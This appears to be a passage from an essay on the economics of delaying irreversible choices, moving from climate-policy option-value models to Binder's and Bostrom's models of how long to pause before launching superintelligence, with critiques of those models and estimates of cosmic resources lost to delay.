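Assuming that q is the same in both cases often makes waiting look better than it is. If the same rock runs under both sites, the upstream town will want to build only when the rock is sound, which is exactly when the first town wants its own site. Suppose the site is never lost when the rock leaks, the report is perfect and there is no damage to the farms. Waiting is then better as long as the chance of losing the site *given sound rock* is below 60 per cent, which means an overall chance below 30 per cent, since the rock is sound only half the time. The house buyer has the same problem when rival bidders have ordered their own surveys, because they bid if the roof is sound and drop out if it is rotten.

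### When acting and waiting are both irreversible

Once the upstream town can permanently take the farms' water, the first town faces *two-sided irreversibility*, in which both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses. Early work on quasi-option value mostly concerned cases where irreversibility only favored waiting. Building a dam, for example, destroys a valley and spends money that can't be recovered, and both are reasons to wait. In climate policy, however, preserving the environment itself requires investment, and economists have disagreed for decades about whether the irreversibility of that investment or of environmental damage matters more.

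Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, contrasts the *sunk costs* of a policy with its *sunk benefits*. A power company that installs equipment to cut emissions cannot get the money back if pollution turns out to be fairly harmless, which is a reason to wait. But the damage that a policy would prevent may be just as permanent, and avoiding it is a sunk benefit that people can secure only by acting in time. An analyst will be too ready to favour adopting the policy if they ignore the sunk costs, and too reluctant if they ignore the sunk benefits.

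Pindyck's 2001 paper gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion and would end yearly emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant, 2 per cent of which disappears naturally each year. Each ton does $20 of harm a year today. In ten years that figure will become either $10 or $30, with equal chances, and stay there. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, the policy's benefits are worth $2.5 billion, so it passes the ordinary cost-benefit test by $500 million.

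A government that waits ten years will adopt the policy only if the harm turns out to be high. Waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs, because the government may never have to pay and, if it does, it pays later. The extra pollution during the ten years costs $824 million. The chance that harm turns out to be low, so that the government does nothing and the pollution continues, adds $419 million in expected costs. Waiting is therefore better, but by only $87 million.

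If 1 per cent of the pollutant disappears each year instead of 2 per cent, the damage lasts longer and acting now is worth $162 million more than waiting. A small change in how permanent the harm is can therefore reverse the decision. Greater uncertainty favours waiting. If the future harm could be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the average is the same, but waiting is worth $506 million more than acting now, because the government would regret an early policy more if the pollutant turned out to be harmless.

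Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the same conflict for pollutants that build up over time. A government may want to emit less today in case the damage is permanent, or invest less in equipment today in case it is wasted. According to the summary in *Option Values and the Timing of Climate Policy* (Bretteville and Aaheim, 2003), the prospect of learning makes no difference to today's decision if people learn slowly enough compared with the rates at which pollution decays and equipment wears out. If they learn faster, the prospect of learning can favour either emitting less or investing less, depending on those rates and on how much damage people expect.

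Kolstad's numerical work favoured lower emission controls at first, and so more waiting. Critics attributed this result to the model's assumptions. The model represented the irreversibility of pollution by not letting emissions fall below zero, but this limit had no effect because the government never wanted negative emissions. The model also assumed that equipment lasted forever. Brekke and Lystad found in 2000 that the conclusion reversed if the equipment wore out, even slowly.

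Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, modelled a simpler choice and reached a different answer. A government either cuts emissions strongly until 2020 or carries on much as before. In 2020 it learns whether climate damage is high or low, then chooses whether to hold carbon dioxide at 450 or 550 parts per million. In most of the cases Ha-Duong tried, the irreversibility of climate change mattered more than that of investment in cutting emissions, so the prospect of learning favoured early cuts. The option value of cutting early was about half the opportunity cost, which is large enough to change some decisions. The paper also shows that a target can stay on a list of options long after anyone can reach it at a reasonable cost. Ha-Duong observed that holding carbon dioxide at 400 parts per million was already unrealistic in 1998, and that 450 would be too within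 a couple of decades on the existing trend. Carbon dioxide passed 400 parts per million in the mid-2010s.

Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, object that Kolstad and Pindyck fully accounted for the irreversibility of policy but in practice gave little or no effect to that of pollution. In their own model, a planner decides how much to emit and when to pay for a single large clean-up. If the clean-up costs about $10 a ton, the two irreversibilities cancel and the planner could ignore both. Below that price, the planner should tolerate more pollution, since cleaning up later is cheap. At their preferred estimate of $27.28, the planner should pollute less. But greater uncertainty also means the planner should wait until damage is worse before paying for the clean-up, so the result is hard to sum up as either "act sooner" or "wait".

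These models don't support a general case for delay or for speed. They use different assumptions about how long equipment lasts, how quickly pollution decays, how soon people learn and how many chances they get to respond, and each of these can change the answer. For decisions about space or a world constitution, which nobody has modelled in comparable detail, it would be a mistake to assume that waiting is the cautious option just because acting is irreversible. Bretteville and Aaheim suggest comparing the option value lost by doing too little at first, plus the cost of catching up, with the option value lost by doing too much, plus the cost of cutting back.

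### When learning favours a larger first step

Economists usually find that people who expect to learn more should make smaller irreversible commitments, a result called the *irreversibility effect*. It holds for all-or-nothing choices like the dam if people learn as much by waiting as by acting. But many large decisions are matters of degree, such as how many spacecraft to launch or which powers to give a world government, and the effect sometimes fails for these.

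In 1980, Larry Epstein found a way to check whether the prospect of learning favours a small or large first step. De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, explains the reasoning behind it. Someone who expects better information wants the same things as someone who does not, but also has a reason to choose a first step that makes the information useful. The prospect of learning therefore favours a small step if information becomes less useful as the step gets larger, and a large step if it becomes more useful.

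Epstein's condition makes this exact. Let p stand for the later decider's beliefs, and J(x, p) for the best expected result available to them after a first step of size x. If the slope of J with respect to x is concave in p, meaning that its graph bends downwards, better information makes the best first step smaller or leaves it unchanged. If the slope is convex, better information makes it larger or leaves it unchanged. The dam has only two sizes of first step, so the slope becomes a difference. If p is the probability that the rock is sound, the difference between having built and having waited is

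(160p − 60) − max(160p − 60, 0) = min(160p − 60, 0).

This rises in a straight line until p reaches 0.375 and is flat afterwards. It is therefore concave, so the prospect of a geologists' report favours waiting.

In one of Epstein's own examples, the prospect of learning can lead a firm to commit more now. The firm buys machines now and hires workers later, after it learns the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines. If the two mainly work together, the firm buys more, because workers without machines could not take advantage of a high price. Similarly, a society that expects to learn a great deal about distant planets may have reason to build more telescopes and laboratories today, even though it could never recover the cost.

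Attitudes to risk also matter. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, considered a good that may do harm later, and asked whether people who expect science to reveal the harm should use less of it now. With a standard kind of preference, they should use less only if their coefficient of relative risk aversion is below one, and economists often assume higher values. More risk-averse people should use more of it now, at least where no irreversibility constraint limits their later choices. This is partly because people who expect to know more later also expect to cope better, so they have less reason to make sacrifices today.

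Narain, Hanemann and Fisher think that economists have exaggerated the exceptions (*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, 2002). They show that several of the conditions used to guarantee the effect are not necessary for it, so it may still occur when those conditions fail. They also argue that the firm buying machines is not a real exception, because the most flexible number of machines need not be the smallest. This is partly a dispute about what "flexible" means, but it matters in practice because someone who assumes that doing the least keeps the most options open may start from the wrong choice. Gollier and Treich, however, conclude that the advice to keep more flexibility when there is more uncertainty has a weak economic basis, because other effects can outweigh the irreversibility effect. For large decisions that come in degrees, it seems safest to treat the irreversibility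 effect as a presumption and to ask what the first step would let people do with what they learn.

### What to estimate

To judge a postponement, people need to know how fast they will learn, how likely they are to lose the option while they wait, and how bad that loss would be. Waiting longer allows more learning but also raises the chance of losing the option. Suppose the chance of losing the dam site, whether to competition or some catastrophe, is 5 per cent in each year of waiting. The total chance after n years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which can be used to find the longest wait worth accepting for each kind of report.

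| What the town expects | Waiting wins while q is below | Longest wait at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect report; losing the site costs nothing extra | 60% | about 18 years |
| A perfect report; losing the site costs 40 | 33% | about 8 years |
| A report that is right 75% of the time; losing the site costs 40 | 14% | 3 years |

The farms' water is at risk, and ten years is too long to wait for geologists to be certain. The town would do better to build today.

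Nobody has reliable frequencies for losing the chance to settle a galaxy or write a world constitution. It can still help to work out the limit on q and ask whether the real risk is likely to be above or below it. If the limit is 60 per cent and informed people's guesses range from 5 to 20 per cent, they can all support waiting even though they disagree about the risk. If the limit is 14 per cent, they need to study the risk further before anyone can recommend a delay. This comparison also depends on whoever decides later making good use of what they learn.

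People often mistakenly count only one irreversibility. Suppose q is 45 per cent. A council that remembers it cannot restore the valley, but forgets the farms' water, will value waiting at 50 × 0.55 = 27.5 and decide to wait. The correct figure is 27.5 − 40 × 0.45 = 9.5, which is less than half the value of building now. A council that makes the opposite mistake, and assumes it could abandon a leaking dam at no cost, will value building now at 50 and see no reason to wait for a report.

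Knowledge does not usually arrive just because time passes. Early models often assumed that it does, as a simplification, but Fisher and Hanemann call this unrealistic because someone usually has to pay for research. If the town waits but never hires the geologists, waiting is worth at most 20 × (1 − q) − 40 × q, or 20 − 60q, which is worse than building now at any risk above zero. The OECD likewise concludes that there is nothing to gain from delay when nobody can resolve the ignorance.

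Even good research may not make a decision easier. Bretteville and Aaheim point out that the UN's climate panel gave a wider range for future warming in 2001 than in 1995, which they attribute to better science. The wider range may still have been valuable, because information is valuable when it could change what people do, even if it doesn't make them more certain. With moral questions, it is harder to judge how much confidence an answer deserves. Geologists eventually find out whether a dam leaks and can compare their reports with the results. Philosophers who agreed on a theory of value after a thousand years would have no such record, so it would be hard to say whether their answer deserved 75 per cent confidence or 60, and in the town's case that difference would decide whether the report was worth anything.

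Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the Californian coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. This strengthens the case for some development, but not necessarily for much, because a few wells may reveal most of what the company needs to know. Thinking and argument may help people decide whether large numbers of barely happy lives are better than none, but they are less likely to reveal how a settlement several light years away would govern itself. Waiting alone teaches people little about questions like the second, and they would learn more from a small trial, provided they could still end it if it went badly.

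## Add up the risk of catastrophe during the wait

A town that loses its dam site can still build something else, but a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently ruins civilisation removes every option, including the ones people were waiting to choose between. The chance of such a catastrophe in any one year may be small, but anyone who proposes to wait for centuries has to add it up over the whole wait.

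If the risk of catastrophe is b each year, the chance of avoiding one for n years is (1 − b)ⁿ. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, though he didn't mean this as a permanent rate. If the rate did stay constant, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent. The chance of surviving long enough to complete the 10,000-year debate that MacAskill once pictured would be about one in 80 million.

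| Risk per century | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | 1 in 80 million | practically nil |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | practically nil |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99% |

This is why Ord and MacAskill put existential security before the long reflection. The table also shows that a longer reflection requires more security. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If humanity removed every danger of its own making but none of the natural ones, it would probably survive a reflection of 10,000 years, but probably not one of a million.

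### Background risk and transition risk

*Background risk* is the chance of catastrophe each year that people wait. *Transition risk* is the one-time chance that the postponed step will itself end in catastrophe. Waiting adds to the total background risk, but it can reduce the transition risk if people use the time to make the step safer.

An overall estimate such as one in six combines the risk of waiting with the risk of the step itself. Ord attributes the largest part of it, about one in ten, to AI that does not share human aims. For someone deciding whether to postpone superintelligence, most of that is the risk of building it, and should not be counted again as a risk of waiting. If the risks are independent, Ord's other estimates come to about 7.4 per cent per century, or 0.08 per cent a year. Leaving out the AI risk raises the estimated chance of surviving a thousand years from 16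 to 46 per cent. If other people might build superintelligence during the wait, the correct figure lies between these two.

### The best moment for a risky step

Binder (2021), in a model that Bostrom cites, gives a simple rule for weighing one kind of risk against the other. Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive both the wait and the step, and that a successful step ends the background risk. Let S be the chance that humanity survives until it takes the step, and P the chance that the step then succeeds. The aim is to make S × P as large as possible. Each extra year of waiting reduces S by the proportion b. It also raises P by the proportion P′ ÷ P, where P′ is the rate at which the chance of success is improving. So people should wait while

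P′ ÷ P > b,

and act once the two sides are equal.

Suppose the transition risk is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year. In the first year, the chance of success rises from 80 to 82 per cent. That is a proportional gain of 2.5 per cent, in return for a background risk of 0.1 per cent, so waiting is an excellent bargain. After ten years the transition risk is about 7 per cent, and another year gains only about 0.75 per cent. In general, if a transition risk of x falls at a continuous rate r, the yearly gain is rx ÷ (1 − x). This equals b when

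x = b ÷ (b + r) = 0.001 ÷ 0.101 ≈ 1%.

The transition risk takes about 30 years to fall from 20 to 1 per cent. Over those years humanity faces a background risk of about 3 per cent in total, so its chance of surviving both the wait and the transition is about 0.97 × 0.99, or 96 per cent. Acting at once would have given it an 80 per cent chance.

| Wait | Transition risk by then | Chance of surviving the wait and the step |
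|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80.0% |
| 10 years | 7.4% | 91.7% |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 95.4% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 96.1% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 95.0% |
| 100 years | almost none | 90.5% |
| 1,000 years | almost none | 36.8% |

With these figures, acting too early is worse than acting too late. Acting 20 years before the best moment loses 4.4 percentage points, while acting 20 years after it loses 1.1. Waiting is worse than acting immediately only if the wait lasts more than 220 years, but a wait that long is quite possible.

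A higher background risk justifies taking a more dangerous step. If the background risk is 1 per cent a year, the best time to act is after about eight years, when the transition risk is still 9 per cent. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war might reasonably estimate its own background risk to be that high, even if the risk to humanity is much lower, and so act sooner than would be best for everyone else. If the background risk never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually take the step however dangerous it is, because otherwise they are certain to die out.

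Binder makes the strong assumption that a successful step ends the background risk. If some of the risk would remain afterwards, the same derivation works, but b should include only the part that the step would remove. A high risk of nuclear war, for example, is no reason to hurry a step that would not help prevent one. Suppose that settling other planets would protect humanity only from natural disasters, removing a risk of about one in a million a year. With the same transition risk as before, people should then wait about 99 years, until the danger of the step had fallen to 1 in 100,000.

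### Counting ordinary deaths

Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence counts only people now alive, so the background risk is different. It is each person's chance of dying from any cause, which is far higher than the chance that humanity dies out. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, or a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. After a successful launch, new medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk at about 0.07 per cent, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old today. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

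His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, it would be 33 per cent. In the discussion under the paper, Bostrom denied that the model shows a 97 per cent risk to be acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions. It also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

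The next model includes that option. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before a launch, m₁ for the rate after a successful one, and r for the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

This is very close to Binder's formula, with the yearly death rate in place of the yearly risk of extinction. The two would match exactly if life after a launch were infinitely valuable. But a death rate of 2.5 per cent is 25 times the background risk in the earlier example. If safety work cuts the launch risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. Someone who starts at 20 per cent should wait about eight months, compared with 30 years under Binder's formula in that example.

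| Yearly fall in launch risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

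These figures are Bostrom's, except for the 31.4 years, which corrects an error that a reader found by rerunning the model. Long waits are best only when the launch is very dangerous and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves quickly, the work is soon done, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting does little to reduce the risk.

Other assumptions change the dates but not the overall pattern much. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, because the distant centuries a launch might bring count for less. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is best to launch at once. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying today, so Bostrom also tries a version where each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before. The wait is then 1.1 years, and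 the risk at launch is still 17.9 per cent.

### Pausing when the system exists

Safety progress is unlikely to be steady. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to examine, and slowest after they have tried the obvious things. He therefore divides the wait into the time until someone can build AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at least equal to a person's, and a deliberate pause before anyone deploys it widely. In his scenarios, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for the five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on.

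If the system already exists and launching it today would carry a 20 per cent risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. At 5 per cent risk it is 3.6 months, and at 80 per cent it is 6.3 years. These are the dates on which the assumed rate of progress drops, so a different guess about when researchers run out of good ideas would change them. The conclusion that a pause is worth most while people are learning fastest seems more reliable.

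In some versions, decision-makers can also speed up the first stage. Suppose AGI is ten years away, a launch today would carry a 20 per cent risk, and that risk falls by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan is to launch about 3.6 months after AGI arrives. If they can bring the date forward, the best plan is what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which here means building AGI immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years before launching.

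If the concern is extinction, only the second half of the slogan is right. In this example, hurrying brings the launch forward by nine years and raises the launch risk from about 8.3 to 10.5 per cent. Nine years is a long time for people with a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, so the extra risk may be worth taking. At Binder's background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, hurrying avoids less than 1 percentage point of risk over the nine years and adds more than 2. The case for pausing once the system exists applies on either view, because a few months of very rapid progress are worth having.

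Another model assumes that nobody knows the true launch risk, which is initially equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. These tests usually expose very dangerous systems but don't distinguish well between tolerable ones. If the risk stayed the same from one test to the next, a system with an 80 per cent risk would pass five in a row about once in 3,000 attempts. A system with a 20 per cent risk would do so about a third of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk 59 per cent of the time.

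Developers in this model choose a rule for responding to test results instead of fixing a launch date in advance. In one scenario where the system already exists, they wait 1.4 years on average if its true starting risk is 1 per cent and 8.9 years if it is 99 per cent. Compared with the best fixed date, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The tests have some value in both scenarios, provided that the people in charge would delay after a failure.

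### Objections to counting only the living

Most critics object to what these models count. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make future generations a central concern, leaves them out. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves an analysis that includes future people for later work. Haggstrom does not think this excuses publishing the narrower analysis first, when policymakers might act on it. He also objects that the models count years of healthy life instead of people's preferences. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

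Haggstrom's third complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a launch should at least have solid majority support. This objection would stand even if every number in the models were correct, just as a surgeon who is right about the odds still needs the patient's permission to operate.

Commenters made similar arguments in the forum discussion of the paper. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and that years of healthy life do not capture this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have staked everything on a very small chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago as a result.

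Bostrom replied that he does not hold the view he was modelling, or at least does not think it is the whole truth. He thinks it deserves some weight alongside other views, and that it helps to work out what each implies separately. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. He told Kulveit that one can work out how a choice would affect various people's interests without settling who should make it. He also said that people care about their ageing parents as well as their children, and that concern for parents moves the best date in the opposite direction from concern for children. This is a fair answer about families, but it leaves out the wish that humanity should continue, which no equal and opposite wish offsets.

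One reader tested how much this omission matters. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, launching after eight months gives people now alive about 1,120 years of life on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008. The launch risk would then be about 6 per cent instead of 18.6. For every combination in the basic model, the same sacrifice added at least four years to the wait. A short delay is therefore best only for someone who gives almost no weight to people not yet born.

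That reader also pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the launch risk stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would also be acceptable under the 97 per cent threshold. Most people would think this monstrous. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing a random group differently from allowing technology to develop, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The comparison still shows that an average is a poor guide to whether a gamble is right.

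In the basic model, if the best wait today is three years, next year it will be two, even if the population then also has 40 years left on average. The launch risk will have fallen, while the risk level at which to launch will have stayed the same. The same reader's worry that the models would recommend delay for ever is more serious if safety work stalls or the people in charge keep changing that level.

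Several readers also thought the paper too quick to assume that people now alive must choose between superintelligence and an early death. Medicine might extend life without superintelligence, and some people hope that doctors could revive patients preserved at very low temperatures. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a reason to launch later. He said that if people could make themselves and their civilisation safe by other means, even a view that counts only the living would favour a much slower pace.

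### Whether the danger is temporary

Anyone who plans a long wait also needs a view about how background risk will change. Many who think the risk is high today believe that humanity is in a *time of perils*, when it can build weapons that could destroy it but has not yet learned to control them. If humanity survives this period, they expect the risk to fall to a very low level and stay there.

The total risk depends on how fast the annual risk falls, as well as whether it falls. A risk of one in six per century is about 0.18 per cent a year. If that rate halved every 70 years, humanity would have about an 83 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, the same as its chance of surviving one century at the present rate. If it halved every 700 years, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 16 per cent.

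According to Bostrom's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) gave an economic reason to expect the risk of catastrophe to fall. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while staying alive is worth as much as ever, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Humanity is now advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use. Faster growth could shorten this period and so improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it raised the risk for a while.

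Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell developed the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), adding that faster progress reduces the time humanity spends at each level of technology. Suppose existing weapons carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year until someone develops a defence. The total risk is about 9.5 per cent if that takes 100 years and about 4.9 per cent if it takes 50. The argument works for background risk but not in the same way for transition risk, because doing an experiment that might destroy the world sooner doesn't make it safer. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that speed can increase the danger if it adds to the risk directly or if policy is bad enough.

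The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there is good reason to expect the risk to fall far and fast enough. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that if the risk stays constant at one in six per century, humanity can expect about five more centuries. Removing only this century's risk would raise that to six. So people who think the risk is high need to show that the danger will end before they can claim that surviving this century secures an enormous future.

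Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to how much people consume. That may fit climate change, but the dangers that worry Ord most, engineered diseases and AI, come from new knowledge, which a rich society may produce more of. He also doubts the two other usual reasons for optimism. Settlements on other planets would help against asteroids but much less against a hostile superintelligence, and it is hard to show that humanity will soon become far wiser.

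Neither side has much direct evidence, since nobody has observed a civilisation pass through such a period. Thorstad's argument doesn't rule out a fall in risk that nobody can yet explain, and the economic argument depends on societies buying the safety they want. They may not, because protection against extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. Even if Aschenbrenner and Trammell are right, their argument supports only some kinds of waiting. A pause on one dangerous technology might leave growth and work on defences largely unaffected. A period of reflection that halted technological progress in general would keep humanity in danger for as long as it lasted, which is another reason Ord's narrower proposal is easier to defend.

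### Treating background risk as fixed

The usual mistake at this stage is to multiply a fixed annual background risk by the length of the wait, even though waiting may change that risk. In the example that gave a 30-year wait, suppose the background risk is 0.5 per cent a year instead of 0.1, because the tension caused by postponement makes war more likely. The best wait falls to about 14 years, and the chance of surviving both the wait and the step falls to 89 per cent. Waiting the original 30 years would reduce that chance to 85 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for acting at once.

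Bostrom thinks the risk may well rise in this way just before anyone launches superintelligence. Somewhat less capable AI systems could help people make biological weapons, or raise the stakes between rival states enough to cause a major war. Badly designed pauses can create further dangers. In the earlier example with a 20 per cent launch risk, doubling the yearly death rate during the pause would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to between six and seven months. But if treatments for ageing arrived first and cut the death rate to 0.07 per cent a year, the best pause for a system with a 50 per cent launch risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

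People can also use the wait to reduce the background risk. Suppose that in the 30-year example they cut it by 5 per cent a year, by controlling dangerous pathogens and keeping nuclear forces off high alert. The best wait then doubles to about 60 years, and the chance of surviving both the wait and the step rises to 98 per cent. The longer wait is best only if this work gets done, so a proposal for a long wait should name who will do it and who will pay.

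## Estimate the cosmic resources lost to delay

Even if humanity comes through a long wait safely, it will have less of the universe to use afterwards. Space is expanding, so every year some distant galaxies pass beyond the reach of anything people could send. Meanwhile, stars burn their fuel with nobody to use the light. These losses are permanent and enormous in absolute terms, but for any wait shorter than several million years they are a tiny share of what is available.

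### How fast galaxies pass out of reach

Light that leaves Earth today can travel forever, but it will reach only a limited number of galaxies because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region it can reach the *affectable universe*. In the standard model of cosmology, the edge of this region is now 16.5 billion light years away. Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin (2025), in *Cosmological horizons*, get 16.59 billion from slightly different measurements. Since nothing travels faster than light, nobody on Earth can ever affect anything further away. Less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can see are still within reach.

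To calculate the radius, let a(t) be the scale of space at time t compared with today, so that a is 1 now and grows later. In a short time dt light covers a distance c dt, which is worth c dt ÷ a(t) in today's distances. Adding these up from now into the infinite future gives

r = ∫ c dt ÷ a(t) ≈ 16.5 billion light years.

A flash that leaves next year misses the first year of this sum. Since a is almost exactly 1 during that year, the flash reaches one light year less far. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume that passes out of reach each year is

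3 × 1 ÷ 16.5 billion = 1 in 5.5 billion.

Ord rounds the annual loss to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies out of roughly 20 billion. Over a million years, the loss comes to about 0.02 per cent.

Real spacecraft would be slower than light, but each year of delay would still remove about the same share of the galaxies they could reach. A ship that averages a tenth of the speed of light can go a tenth as far as light, and so reach a thousandth as many galaxies. Waiting can even extend humanity's reach if engineers use the time to build faster ships. A ship that is 1 per cent faster can go 1 per cent further, which makes up for about 160 million years of delay.

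### Stars burning with nobody there

Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* how many lives could be supported by the energy of suns now "illuminating and heating empty rooms." He counts about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy. With a planet-sized computer, each star might power 10⁴² operations a second, and he estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, for a total of 10³⁸. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. If only biological humans count, at ten billion to a star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

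These figures depend on computers that nobody has built, but Bostrom's argument requires only that the numbers be huge. The numbers could easily be larger, since by Ord's count the affectable universe contains at least a hundred million times as many stars as the supercluster.

How much this loss matters to a later civilisation depends on whether it can draw energy from a star's remaining mass. A star like the Sun burns for about ten billion years, so a million-year wait wastes 0.01 per cent of its light. But Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that a typical star turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light over its whole life. Ord points out that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, about 80 times as much. A civilisation that learned to exploit this after a million years would still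 have almost all of the star's energy available, because the star would have turned only about one part in 15 million of its mass into light.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though his numbers seem to give them an overwhelming reason to hurry. Delay loses the lives that people could have lived in the meantime, but extinction would lose all future lives. He therefore thinks that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He argues that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. He doesn't show the arithmetic, but if a galaxy stays useful for a billion years, ten million years is 1 per cent of that.

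Ord estimates that losing 1 per cent of the affectable universe would take about 50 million years. His figure differs from Bostrom's because Bostrom counts the time during which galaxies go unused, while Ord counts the galaxies that nobody can reach any more. Both losses occur, so if galaxies were useful for only a billion years, the total loss from a ten-million-year delay would be about 1.2 per cent, with 1 per cent from unused time and 0.2 per cent from galaxies moving out of reach. If galaxies were useful for a trillion years, as they might be to people who could live by the light of the smallest stars, the loss from unused time would fall to 0.001 per cent, and nearly all of the total would come from galaxies moving out of reach.

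A percentage point of risk is also worth more than 1 per cent of the future unless success is already almost certain. Suppose a wait loses a share f of the galaxies but raises the chance that humanity eventually settles them from p to p′. The wait breaks even when

p′ × (1 − f) = p.

The table uses Ord's estimates of f, except for the 10,000-year figure, which is calculated from his yearly rate. The last column shows how much the wait would have to add to a 50 per cent chance of success to make up for the lost resources.

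| Wait | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Percentage points needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.0001 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1 |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 12.5 |
| 10 billion years | 80% | no gain is enough |

After about 150 billion years, nobody here could reach anything beyond the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together.

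Someone deciding when to take a risky step can add this loss to the yearly background risk, but doing so will rarely change the answer, because even the natural risk of extinction, at about one in a million a year, is some 5,500 times larger. In the earlier example, where the danger of the step started at 20 per cent and fell at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, the best wait was 30 years. If the loss of galaxies were the only drawback of waiting, the best wait would be about 185 years, by which time the danger would have fallen to about two in a billion.

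### Which views count the loss

Bostrom's argument assumes that the value of good lives adds up, however many there are and whenever people live them. He says it is enough if some important part of what matters adds up this way. But someone who thinks 20 billion flourishing galaxies would be hardly better than 19 billion has little reason to mind losing a few, and someone who expects life in those galaxies to be bad on balance would think it good to lose them.

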